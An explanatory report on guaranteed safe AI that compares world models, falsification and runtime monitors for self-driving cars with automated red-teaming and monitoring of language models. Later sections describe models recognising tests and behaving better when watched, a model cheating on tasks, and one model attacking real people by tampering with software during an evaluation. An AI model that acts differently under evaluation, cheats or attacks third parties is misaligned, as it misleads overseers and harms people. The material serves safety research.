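A specification can forbid an outcome, but a verifier also needs a world model to work out which actions could lead to it. Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can build a good enough model of surroundings that include people, who are hard to predict and may react to the system itself. Advocates mainly reply that the model only has to allow for a range of behaviour that includes what people actually do, without predicting which behaviour will occur.

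### Models that allow more than can happen

The following-distance proof already works this way. It assumes only that the car in front will not reverse or brake harder than a set limit. The proof holds for anything the driver does within those limits, so it doesn't need to predict what the driver will do.

A model like this is a sound over-approximation, meaning it allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. That can be true without the model specifying the exact temperature. Logicians call a model sound if everything it implies is true, and complete if it implies everything that is true. A safety proof requires a sound model, but the model need not be complete.

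Dalrymple and colleagues define soundness formally, and their definition is simplest without probabilities. Let a(x) be the model's description of the real state x. In traffic, x includes every driver's mood and the wear on every tyre, while a(x) might contain only positions and speeds. The model is sound if, whenever the real system can go from x to y, the model can go from a(x) to a(y). Every real drive therefore has a run in the model that matches it step by step. Positions are enough to tell whether two cars touch, so if no run of the model contains a collision, no real drive does either. The proof doesn't mention the drivers' moods, although they affect how people drive.

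### What a wider model costs

An easy way to make a model of the surroundings sound is to have it allow a wider range of behaviour. The proof must then cover that wider range, which may leave the system with fewer actions it is permitted to take.

Suppose a pedestrian is standing two metres to the side of a car's path and may step out at any moment. The car responds in ρ = 0.5 seconds and brakes at b = 4 m/s². If the pedestrian needs T seconds to reach the car's path, a car at speed v must either pass within that time or stop before it gets there. It can always do one or the other only if its stopping distance, v·ρ + v²/(2b), is no longer than the distance v·T that it covers in T seconds. Ignoring the car's length and any swerving, this gives a speed limit:

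v ≤ 2b(T − ρ)

If pedestrians in the model can walk at up to 1 m/s, T is 2 seconds and the car may drive at up to 12 m/s (43 km/h). If they can walk at 2 m/s, the limit falls to 4 m/s (14 km/h). If they can run at 4 m/s, the limit is zero, so the car is provably safe only when stationary. Human drivers pass people on the pavement much faster than this because they assume that hardly anyone will run into the road. RSS also has to assume that other road users behave reasonably.

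An agent that emails customers about unpaid bills might have the specification that none of its emails may lead to a serious loss for anyone. A model that allows every possible reaction includes a customer who pays with the rent money, and one who forwards the email to a fraudster who copies its layout. Under that model, any email could lead to a reaction that breaks the specification, so a gatekeeper would block them all. Sending nothing isn't provably safe either, since a customer who gets no reminder may lose their insurance.

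The designers could instead assume that the customer will only pay, reply or ignore the email. Many emails would then pass verification, but the model would no longer be sound, because real customers do other things. Braking can be measured on a scale, so engineers can choose a limit high enough to be sound but low enough to be practical. In the following-distance example, raising the front car's assumed maximum braking from 8 to 9 m/s² adds only about 3 m to the gap. Reactions to an email have no such scale, and it is hard to see how designers could choose a set of reactions that is both sound and practical.

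In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound over-approximations are feasible. A model is vacuous if it allows so much that it supports no useful proof. His criticism seems right for the email agent but is too broad for traffic, since simulated cars have reached the shoulder while obeying goal-aware RSS rules.

### The world-model scale

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The last column gives examples for a self-driving car.

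| Level | World model | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data and the code | A driving network trained on recorded trips |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | A neural network that generates video of what traffic does next |
| 2 | Machine-learned models of cause and effect, with probabilities, tested for whether they take human-made models seriously enough | Learned models of drivers, compared with published traffic research |
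| 3 | Models of cause and effect, with probabilities, that human experts have fully audited | The same models after traffic engineers have checked every part |
| 4 | Models formally proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics | A model of braking derived from the mechanics of brakes and tyres |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that the planner never requests more than 130 km/h |

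Levels 0 and 5 both lack a world model. At level 0 the system depends on assumptions that nobody has written down, while at level 5 it depends on none. A level 5 proof is therefore the strongest, but it can cover only the system's own outputs, because proving anything about their effects requires a world model. The email agent could have a level 5 proof that it writes only to addresses on a list and never sends more than one message per address per week. The proof would hold for any customers, but would not cover what they do after reading the message.

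Different parts of the RSS model fit different levels. Its equations of motion come from mechanics, as at level 4, but people chose its limits on other drivers' behaviour, and experts can check them, which is closer to level 3. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such mixtures. They suggest that engineers might model a system's sensors at level 5, but accept that the same rigour won't be available for social phenomena. A guarantee that nobody gets hurt depends on both the physical and social parts of a model, so a rigorous physical part can't make up for a weaker social one.

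### People as a set of possible behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would amount to artificial general intelligence. They propose treating people as nondeterministic instead, much as the following-distance proof treats the driver in front. The model contains a set of possible behaviours for each person but assigns them no probabilities, and the verifier has to allow for every combination of behaviours. A behaviour may itself involve chance, such as running one red light in 1,000.

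This keeps the model readable, but the verifier can no longer rely on averages. In the earlier power-grid example, 10,000 households each had a 5 per cent chance of boiling a kettle at a given moment, and more than 600 kettles at once was very unlikely. If the model includes only the two options for each household, boiling a kettle or not, without their probabilities, it allows all 10,000 kettles at once. At 2 kW each, they would need 20 MW, twice what the cable could carry. The verifier could not prove that the cable would never be overloaded, even if the AI system never charged its battery.

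A compromise is to give a range of probabilities. If each household's chance of having its kettle on is between 4 and 6 per cent, and the households act independently, more than 700 kettles at once is very unlikely. The range allows for doubt about the exact figure, but not for half-time in a cup final, when the households stop acting independently. Ammann's 2026 revision of Dalrymple's plan calls for a modelling language that can represent both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, which nobody can express as a single probability. Engineers could then use averages where they have good reason to and worst cases elsewhere, but they would still have to decide which applies.

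### How errors accumulate

A model of people will probably leave something out, so a proof that relies on one has to allow for occasional model errors. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the highest chance of a model error at each of n steps. If ε is 0.001, the guarantee falls to about 90 per cent after 100 steps and 37 per cent after 1,000. Keeping it at 99 per cent for 1,000 steps would require an ε of about one in 100,000.

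These figures are lower bounds, because a system may stay safe even when its model is wrong. For example, the driver in front may brake harder than the model allows, but the gap may be long enough to avoid a collision.

The calculation also multiplies probabilities, which is valid if a model that has been right so far has at most an ε chance of error at the next step. If ε is only the error rate for each step on its own, the errors could be spread so that every run of 1,000 steps contains exactly one. The probability of no errors is then only guaranteed to be at least 1 − nε, which is 90 per cent after 100 steps and zero after 1,000.

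When the surroundings include people, model errors may not be random. A fraudster who writes to a payments agent looks for a message that its designers didn't anticipate. Once he finds one, the chance of a model error at that step is close to 1, however rare such errors are with ordinary customers.

Researchers also have to measure ε. By the same rule as for miles without a crash, it takes about 3,000 steps without a model error to show with 95 per cent confidence that ε is at most 0.001, and about 300,000 to show that it is at most 0.00001. For the braking model, they can use recorded traffic to count how often drivers brake harder than the assumed limit. For the email agent, they would have to find out everything each customer did because of a message, and some of the consequences might take months to appear.

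### World models that AI helps to build

Engineers can't write a detailed model of an economy or a city by hand, so Dalrymple and colleagues consider two ways for AI to do much of the work. In one, a language model would write the world model as a probabilistic program. People could probably read the program, since language models learn from code that people wrote. This approach would reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly experts audit the program. Dalrymple and colleagues expect accurate prediction to be the main difficulty.

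Alternatively, software could start with many candidate theories and give more weight to those that fit the data. The exact calculation is usually infeasible, but neural networks and sampling methods can approximate it, and the approximation improves with more computing. Engineers can estimate how far the result is from the exact calculation, but this estimate doesn't measure how well the theories describe the world. If every candidate theory assumes that customers act independently, the model will still be wrong when customers talk to each other, however much computing it uses.

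A learned model can work well without an error bound. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model. The engineers approximated it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann acknowledges that this approximation has no certified error bound, though a monitor could detect when the real ball deviates from it. The robot's designers didn't need a bound because a missed ball only loses a point, but a gatekeeper for a dangerous system would need one.

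Neither Dalrymple and colleagues nor Ammann offers an error bound for a learned model of how people behave. The 2026 revision of Dalrymple's plan lists epidemiology and macroeconomics as possible applications, but suggests that such fields may require shifting the target of verification "from correctness to consistency". A consistency check could catch an epidemic model in which more people are vaccinated than live in the country. But a consistent model may still be badly wrong about how many people will obey a lockdown, and the check provides no ε for the calculation.

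### Limiting what an AI system can tell people

Ammann wants to use gatekeepers to contain AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology. One commenter on her essay asked for a sketch of either a sound over-approximation of human psychology or a specification that would prevent such exploitation. The request was fair because a gatekeeper that approves messages to people depends on one or the other.

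Another commenter derived a way to model people from Ammann's proposal to have an AI system convey at most one bit per task, by either giving the only correct solution or declining. Under this model, it would be assumed that no message of fewer than N bits can manipulate a person, while longer messages could cause any reaction. People could then safely use the system fewer than N times, and the only psychological fact needed would be the value of N.

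Nobody knows that value. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one of more than a million prepared messages, so N could be uncomfortably small. The commenter who set out the idea raised several other problems:

- 1,000 hostile bits in a minute are probably more dangerous than 1,000 in a year, so there would have to be different limits for different periods.
- The system might leak information through how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses.
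- Several AI systems might combine their bits, unless someone can prove that they don't coordinate.
- Drugs and diseases also affect people's minds, so the physical surroundings would need a separate proof.

Counting bits also doesn't measure how much harm an answer can do. The limit on bits is useful against persuasion and hidden messages, but not against wrong answers. If someone asks whether a mushroom is edible, a wrong "yes" can kill them, even though it is only one bit. To prevent that, the gatekeeper needs a proof that the answer is correct, which requires a good model of mushrooms.

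*To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence* describes a way to make each bit from a powerful AI system more useful, by placing a weaker but trusted system between it and the user. Suppose a patient asks which drug to take, and the trusted system has narrowed the choice to two that seem equally good. One bit from the powerful system is enough to choose between them, and the trusted system can write the reply. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. If the trusted system gives each drug a 50 per cent chance and the powerful one always picks the same drug, the divergence is exactly one bit. With 1,000 equally likely drugs, it would be about ten bits.

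This makes a strict limit much more practical, but mainly for questions that the weaker system can almost answer by itself. The email agent could meet a one-bit limit by deciding once a week whether to send each customer a standard reminder written by a person. Each customer would then receive at most 52 bits a year from the agent. An agent that negotiated payment plans in its own words would exceed that yearly total in its first message.

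### Heavyweight and lightweight methods

Modelling takes a lot of work even when no people are involved. In *製造業の現場と自動運転の未来を支えるソフトウェア技術*, a talk on software for manufacturing and automated driving, Hasuo (2024) describes methods for proving that a mathematical model of a car satisfies a requirement as heavyweight. Carmakers already have detailed simulation models, but these are mainly for calculating numbers and usually don't help with logical proofs. Building a model takes months, whereas a formal requirement is between one and about 50 lines long. One of his one-line examples requires a car that is in first gear with its engine turning at more than 3,500 revolutions per minute to be in second gear within one second.

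Hasuo's group therefore turned to lightweight methods, which formalise only the requirement. One application was finding every dangerous passing manoeuvre in a driving log, which used to take tens of hours of manual inspection or specially written programs. With the group's software, an engineer writes a formula of fewer than ten lines, and the software checks 100,000 events per second.

RSS, which Hasuo covers in the same talk, also avoids modelling the inside of every car, but it relies on assumptions about what drivers do. Searching a log doesn't need those assumptions, because the log records what people actually did. A company could write a short rule that its agent must never email a customer who has asked it to stop. At the speed Hasuo reports, software could check a million logged events against that rule in ten seconds. It would find every recorded breach, but only after the customer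 had received the email. To find breaches earlier, engineers have to create the situations themselves, with simulated traffic for a car or simulated customers for an agent.

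## Searching for failures in driving simulators and in language models

Falsification automatically creates test situations and searches for one in which the system breaks a rule. Automated red-teaming, in which developers use one program to attack their own language model with prompts, works nearly the same way. But a score or a search that finds no failures means much less for a language model than for a car.

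### The search loop

Suppose the gap to the car in front must always be at least 5 m. In signal temporal logic (STL), the language that Reimann and colleagues used to describe hazards, this rule is G(gap ≥ 5). STL also gives each recorded run a robustness value, which for this rule is the smallest gap during the run minus 5 m. A smallest gap of 6 m gives +1, and one of 4 m gives −1. A negative value means the car broke the rule.

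The search repeats four steps:

1. Choose a scenario by setting a few parameters, such as speeds, distances and how hard the other car brakes.
2. Simulate it.
3. Calculate the robustness value of the run.
4. Stop if the value is negative. Otherwise, pass the scenario and its value to an optimiser, which proposes a new scenario.

For example, take two cars travelling at 20 m/s. When the front car brakes, the rear car responds after half a second and brakes at 4 m/s², so it needs 60 m to stop. The search can vary the starting gap and the front car's braking:

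| Run | Starting gap | Front car's braking | Smallest gap | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 m | 5 m/s² | 26 m | +21 |
| 2 | 46 m | 8 m/s² | 11 m | +6 |
| 3 | 41 m | 8 m/s² | 6 m | +1 |
| 4 | 39 m | 8 m/s² | 4 m | −1 |

If each run returned only a pass or fail, the first three would have the same result, and the optimiser would have no information about what to change. The values show that harder braking brought the cars 15 m closer and that a shorter starting gap brought them closer still.

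The value of a longer formula is calculated from the values of its parts. "Always" takes the lowest value over the period in question, "eventually" takes the highest, "and" takes the lower of its two parts, and "not" reverses the sign. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses the rule that a car's speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. In one run, the car starts at full throttle and eases off the throttle later. Its speed peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds, so the value is about +0.4, and the car may go faster afterwards without breaking the rule. If the car stays at full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 and the value is about −0.2.

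Taking the lower of two values causes trouble when a formula combines quantities on different scales. Suppose the speed must stay below 120 and the engine below 4,000 revolutions per minute. At a speed of 110 and 3,900 revolutions, the margins are 10 and 100, so the value is 10. If the engine speeds up by another 50 revolutions, the value is still 10, so it doesn't reflect that the engine is nearly at its limit, and the optimiser can't use that information. ForeSee, one of the tools Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared, avoids this by measuring only selected parts of the formula and treating the rest as true or false.

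### What searches find in driving simulators

A search that scores scenarios by how close the vehicles come can keep finding the same type of crash. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier tool, AV-Fuzzer, found mostly one type of collision over 100 search steps. AV-Fuzzer builds each new generation of scenarios from those in which the vehicles came closest, so it drops scenarios in which another vehicle is still some way off but could become dangerous. Finding many versions of one crash is of little use to engineers, since a single repair may fix them all.

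Chen and colleagues first search for conflicts, in which two vehicles reach the same place within a short time of each other. Each scenario sets the speed and direction of every other vehicle second by second. If the tested car reaches a shared spot well before another vehicle, the method makes that vehicle 1 m/s faster and runs the scenario again. After several rounds, it picks the scenario with the most conflicts, and only then uses distance to turn them into collisions. On a straight road, the method found up to 12 types of collision in Baidu's Apollo driving software in one run, out of an unknown total, while AV-Fuzzer found 6 and another tool, MOSAT, found 10.

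The result also depends on the simulator. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compares fast simulators, which give the driving software the exact positions of obstacles, with realistic ones that imitate sensors and vehicle physics in more detail. A scenario can be safe in one and end in a crash in the other. Engineers waste time on crashes that occur only in the fast simulator. Crashes that occur only in the realistic one are a worse problem, because a search in the fast simulator misses them.

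SimFusion runs a sample of scenarios in both simulators and trains a classifier to predict where they will agree. The search then uses the fast simulator where agreement is likely and the realistic one everywhere else. In more than 27,000 test runs, Sorokin and colleagues tried SimFusion and other methods on two driving systems and three scenarios, including a pedestrian crossing the road. SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as a search that used only the realistic simulator, and it needed 31 per cent fewer realistic runs. All of these failures were confirmed in the realistic simulator. But even that simulator is a model of the road, so both simulators can agree on a result that would be wrong on a real road.

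### Language models as the searcher

Most optimisers work only with numbers. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues instead had a language model propose each scenario. Its prompt contained the formula, the names of inputs such as "throttle" and "brake", and the ten most recent attempts, each with its robustness value and the moment in the run that determined that value.

They tested the method on 21 specifications from a competition for falsification tools, covering systems such as an automatic transmission and an F-16's ground-collision avoidance. They ranked tools by how many of ten runs found a violation, and then by how few simulations they needed. The language model came first on 14 of the 21, including two ties. On six, it found a violation in the first simulation of all ten runs. One of these was the speed rule, where full throttle with no braking is an obvious input to try for anyone who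 knows that a throttle controls speed. Random sampling never found a violation of that rule in ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations each.

Much of the advantage came from the words in the prompt. When the inputs had only numbers, a smaller language model needed 25.2 simulations on average to break the speed rule, and it found no violation in one run out of ten. Once the prompt included the names and the formula, it needed 1.4 simulations on average and found a violation in every run. Where names give no useful hint, the method can do worse than random sampling. For one specification of a neural-network controller, the larger model found a violation in one run out of ten, while random sampling found one in every run, after about 39 simulations on average.

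### What a failed search proves about a car

On four specifications, the language model found no violations in ten runs of 100 simulations each. The tool FReaK found violations of all four in every run, averaging 2.4 simulations for one of them. A thousand simulations without a failure were therefore almost no evidence that the system was safe. Two of the four specifications concern gears, which change in whole steps, so the robustness value stayed the same over a wide range of inputs and gave the model no information about which changes were helping.

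A search that finds no failures proves only that the simulated car obeyed the rule in the scenarios that the software ran. If engineers pick scenarios at random from a realistic mix, they can also put an upper limit on the failure rate in that mix, using the same calculation as for miles driven without a crash. An optimiser is much better at finding failures, but it chooses each scenario based on the results of earlier ones. This calculation then no longer applies, so engineers need some random tests as well.

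They can also prove more if they know how quickly the score can change. In the example with two cars, shortening the starting gap by 1 m shortens the smallest gap by 1 m. The second run, which scored +6, therefore shows that the car also obeys the rule for any starting gap down to 40 m, as long as the front car brakes no harder. A few runs like this can cover a range of scenarios.

This is difficult with real driving software. If the car in front is one metre closer, a neural network may choose a different manoeuvre, and engineers usually don't know how much the score could then change. The number of runs also grows quickly, since ten parameters with ten values each make ten billion scenarios. Falsification is therefore mainly a way to find faults, which is why it usually gets only level 4 on the verifier scale of Dalrymple and colleagues.

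### Red-teaming as the same loop

Automated red-teaming has a counterpart for each part of the driving search:

| Part of the search | Car | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Speeds, gaps and manoeuvres of other vehicles | A prompt or, for an agent, a task with files, tools and messages |
| Simulation | A simulator moves the vehicles | The model answers, and an agent acts in simulated surroundings |
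| Score | A measured quantity, such as the smallest gap | A judge model's rating of how harmful the output is |
| Next scenario | An optimiser changes the parameters | A program, often another language model, rewords the prompt or tries a new trick |
| End of the search | The robustness value is negative | The rating reaches a threshold |

Running the test is easier for a chatbot than for a car because testers can use the real product. If the chatbot explains during a test how to build a bomb, the explanation is as dangerous as it would be anywhere else. An agent is more like a car because someone has to simulate whatever it acts on. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The tests were for the UK AI Security Institute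 (AISI), a government body.

The space of scenarios is much larger and less structured for language models. An input in the transmission benchmark is a list of ten numbers, each within a known range. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ prompts of 20 words. Most of them are nonsense, but no list of parameters picks out the meaningful ones.

The score changes most when the search moves from driving simulators to language models. In a driving simulator, software calculates the gap between vehicles from their positions, and any two programs that do this correctly get the same answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to rate answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counts a rating of 0.75 or more as harmful. Engineers also have to choose a threshold for the gap, but they know what 5 m means. Nobody can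 say how much more harm a rating of 0.75 represents than one of 0.5, and another judge might rate the same answer differently.

Such ratings also give the search less guidance. If a model refuses two prompts, both score 0, even if a small change to one of them would make the model comply. The optimiser then has the same difficulty as with the gear specifications.

Judges also make mistakes. A person can read and discard a harmless answer that the judge called harmful, but probably nobody will ever look at a harmful answer that it rated as safe, because the search moves on. When a red-team search finds nothing, the model may have given no harmful answers, or the judge may have failed to recognise them. Using distance to guide a search can also lead it in the wrong direction, as AV-Fuzzer's repeated crashes show, but a collision won't be scored as a safe distance if the gap is calculated correctly.

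### Estimating the probability of rare answers

In the transmission benchmark, the same input always produces the same speeds, so one run is enough to show what an input does. A chatbot normally picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same prompt differently the next time. Angell and colleagues tested how this randomness affects safety by asking five fairly small open models 313 harmful questions, without using any tricks to get around the models' safeguards.

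Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the questions when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. When it answered each question 10,000 times with random sampling, 74.0 per cent of the questions got at least one harmful answer. For another model, Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0 to 27.1 per cent. A red team that tried each question only once would have recorded nearly all the questions as safe.

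Generating 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use a statistical method called importance sampling. They first make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations, which makes it less likely to refuse. They then collect k answers from the copy, among which harmful ones are common, and correct for the difference between the two models:

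estimated risk = (1/k) · Σ h(x) · p(x)/q(x)

For each answer x in the sum, h(x) is 1 if the judge calls it harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model would give that answer, and q(x) is the probability that the copy would give it. Suppose 250 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely than the copy to give each of them. The estimated risk is then 1/2 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. If testers had taken the 500 answers from the original instead, they would have had only a 5 per cent chance of seeing a harmful one.

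In the experiments, the method matched the results of simple repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

It also provides a finer score than the judge's rating. A model may refuse two questions almost every time, yet the risk of a harmful answer may be one in a million for the first and one in a thousand for the second. Angell and colleagues suggest using these risk estimates to guide attacks, much as robustness values guide a search in a driving simulator.

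The estimates varied widely with the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each question 25 times without trying to trick the model under test. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated risk of about 1 in 8 million when asked for the best way to "spread xenophobic attitudes", but 28 per cent when asked for the leading method to "encourage xenophobic stances". A safe result for one prompt is therefore poor evidence about other prompts with the same meaning, so testers can't cover a range of prompts with a few tests the way engineers can in the example with two cars.

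Developers can still estimate the risk for a large set of new questions. Suppose one test question in 1,000 has a risk above 10 per cent. If 5,000 new questions come from the same source, the chance that at least one has a risk above 10 per cent is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3 per cent. Angell and colleagues tested this kind of forecast by randomly dividing 7,725 reworded questions into two groups. Estimates from one group, which held 30 per cent of the questions, were good predictors of the highest risks in the other.

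Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, had already made such forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they tested. They found that the highest risk in a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set. According to Angell and colleagues, direct sampling would have required too much computation, so Jones's team used the probability of one fixed, hand-written harmful answer as a stand-in.

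Testers need the model's weights to make the unsafe copy, which most outsiders don't have for commercial models. The estimates are also reliable only if the judge is right and the copy is reasonably likely to give every kind of harmful answer that the original gives. If the original sometimes gives dangerous medical advice and the copy almost never does, 500 answers from the copy will probably contain no such advice, and the estimate will be too low.

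The forecasts also assume that new questions resemble the test questions, but attackers' questions may not. The check with reworded questions was an easy case, because both groups contained versions of the same questions from the same model. The experiments covered single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering, so they don't show how well the method would work for an agent doing a long task.

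### Models that recognise the test

All these methods assume that a system behaves in tests as it does in use. That is fair for a car's software, apart from simulator errors and cheating like Volkswagen's. But a language model can recognize from the text that a task looks like a test, and it has learned from its training data what tests are for.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people keep track of AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. In 96 per cent of cases in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Google's Gemini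 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without writing this down. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes tests of an earlier version, Mythos Preview. Tools for examining the model's internal activity indicated that it suspected a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts without mentioning this in its reasoning.

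A test can still be useful if the model suspects it is being tested, because the model might have the same suspicion in real use, or behave the same way whatever it believes. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls the second property evaluation invariance and complains that Anthropic says little about how far Mythos 5.2 has it. Anthropic reported that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of the model's audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But this figure doesn't show whether the awareness made those choices better or worse.

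*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 could complete a task by cheating. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent after peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result is right, testing Fable 5.2 only on the labelled version would underestimate its cheating on the unlabelled one by a factor of about five.

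A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly weaken the statistical evidence from passing them. As with miles without a crash, 300 passes on randomly chosen tests support an upper limit of 1 per cent on a model's failure rate. Suppose the model showed signs of suspecting a test in 96 per cent of them. The remaining 12 passes support a limit of only 22 per cent. Discarding all the other tests is the most pessimistic reading, but testers need separate evidence of how suspicion affects the model's behaviour before they can claim a lower limit. They could run 7,500 tests to get 300 without signs of suspicion, but passing all 300 would bring the limit back to 1 per cent only if those tests were typical of real use and the model did not suspect a test without showing it.

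A directed search may make the problem worse, because a scenario probably looks more like a test as an optimiser makes it more extreme. This doesn't matter for a car, which has no reason to brake differently because the traffic seems contrived. With a language model, the search may drift towards scenarios in which the model behaves better than it would in ordinary use.

A red-team search that finds no failures is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a driving-simulator search that finds none. It shows only that a judge found nothing harmful in the answers the model happened to give to the prompts tried, and the model may have suspected it was being tested.

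A failure that testers do find still counts as evidence. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model calls the test a simulation in its reasoning.

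Testers can respond by making tests harder to recognise. AISI has built a tool that does this by imitating realistic working environments, based on an open-source testing program called Petri. The approach is sensible, but testers have to keep improving the imitation as models get better at detecting it.

Evaluators can also look inside the model. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems for deception, wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internals. They could then detect unspoken suspicion and alter the model's internal activity during a test, as evaluators did with Mythos Preview. If they can suppress the suspicion this way, they can run the same test with and without it and measure the difference. Without access, they have to rely on the developer to make that comparison and publish the result.

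## Monitors and fallbacks in vehicles and in LLM agents

A runtime monitor checks a system in real use, so it avoids part of the problem with tests that a model can recognise. One research group has attached monitors to both cars and LLM agents.

### When to switch

In the simplex architecture, a decision module switches from the advanced controller to a simple baseline controller when the RSS condition is about to fail. The baseline controller then carries out the proper response. Eberhart and colleagues explain that the advanced controller takes over again once the condition holds with some margin. Without that margin, control might switch back and forth several times a second.

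The switch has to come early because a moving car can't stop at once. A decision module therefore can't simply check whether the next state is safe, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry, and the module checks ten times a second whether the car will hit it before the next check. The car covers 2 m between checks, so the module does nothing until the lorry is about 2 m away. Even if the car then brakes instantly at 4 m/s², it hits the lorry at more than 19 m/s. The car needs 50 m to stop, so the module should have switched before the lorry was closer than that.

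The fallback can be very simple. In Auto GCAS, a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground, the fallback is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

### What the ERATO MMSD team proved

Other researchers had already recommended using RSS in this way, but Eberhart and colleagues were the first to prove formally that the resulting architecture is safe. They extended dFHL, the logic behind goal-aware RSS, to describe interruptions. In the extended logic, α ↓ C means "carry out manoeuvre α for as long as condition C is true". A fallback is α ↓ C, followed by a second manoeuvre, β, if C fails.

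*Formal Verification of Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that has to reach a target while following another vehicle. The car can slow to a set minimum speed, cruise to the target and then brake, or it can just brake to a standstill. It avoids a collision whatever the vehicle ahead does, but it is guaranteed to reach the target only if that vehicle stays above the minimum speed throughout.

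The guarantee for the case where C fails is harder to prove, because α is safe only while C holds. The proof has to show that when C fails, the car is still in a state from which β is safe. In the example, the gap must still be at least the RSS distance when the vehicle ahead drops below the minimum speed. This turns the requirement to switch while recovery is possible into a precise condition that can be proved.

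The team simulated a fallback from goal-aware RSS to the original RSS rule for pulling over. This fallback has the same structure with one more layer, and the proof for the combination reuses the proofs of the two rules.

According to Hasuo, formal verification analyses a controller as it is, whereas a safety architecture modifies the controller to make it safe. Engineers can also apply a safety architecture to a language model.

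### Checking the plan instead of the controller

A verified fallback controller can be hard to build, particularly when a vehicle's motion follows complicated equations. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, some engineers put most of the verification effort into the fallback and the switching logic, while others make no assumptions about the fallback.

Mehmood and colleagues show how to manage without a verified fallback. Their black-box simplex architecture always keeps a complete backup plan in store and repeats four steps:

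1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller extends it into a plan that begins with that command and should end somewhere safe.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the stored plan stays.
4. The vehicle carries out the next command of the stored plan.

A plan is permanently safe if the vehicle stays safe while following it and then repeating its last command forever. For example, a car can pull over and stop, and a drone can land. Fast fixed-wing aircraft can't stop, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest that they fly in non-intersecting circles until people can intervene. A command is recoverable if a permanently safe plan exists from whatever state the command leads to.

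Suppose each step lasts half a second and a car travelling at 20 m/s is 65 m from an obstacle. The planner proposes to hold the car's speed. Holding it for one step takes 10 m and braking at 4 m/s² takes another 50 m, so the module accepts the plan. Half a second later, 55 m remain and the planner again proposes to hold speed. The new plan would need 60 m, so the module rejects it. The car follows the rest of the stored plan, which is to brake, and stops 5 m short of the obstacle.

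The safety proof is a short induction. The vehicle starts with a permanently safe plan, and the module replaces it only with another. The vehicle therefore stays safe even if either controller is wrong, and if the module runs out of time to check a new plan, the vehicle keeps to the old one. Mehmood and colleagues tested the architecture on simulated F-16s, controlled by neural networks, that had to cross a circle at the same time. The networks alone caused a collision. With the architecture, 15 aircraft crossed in a pattern like a roundabout while staying 1,500 feet apart.

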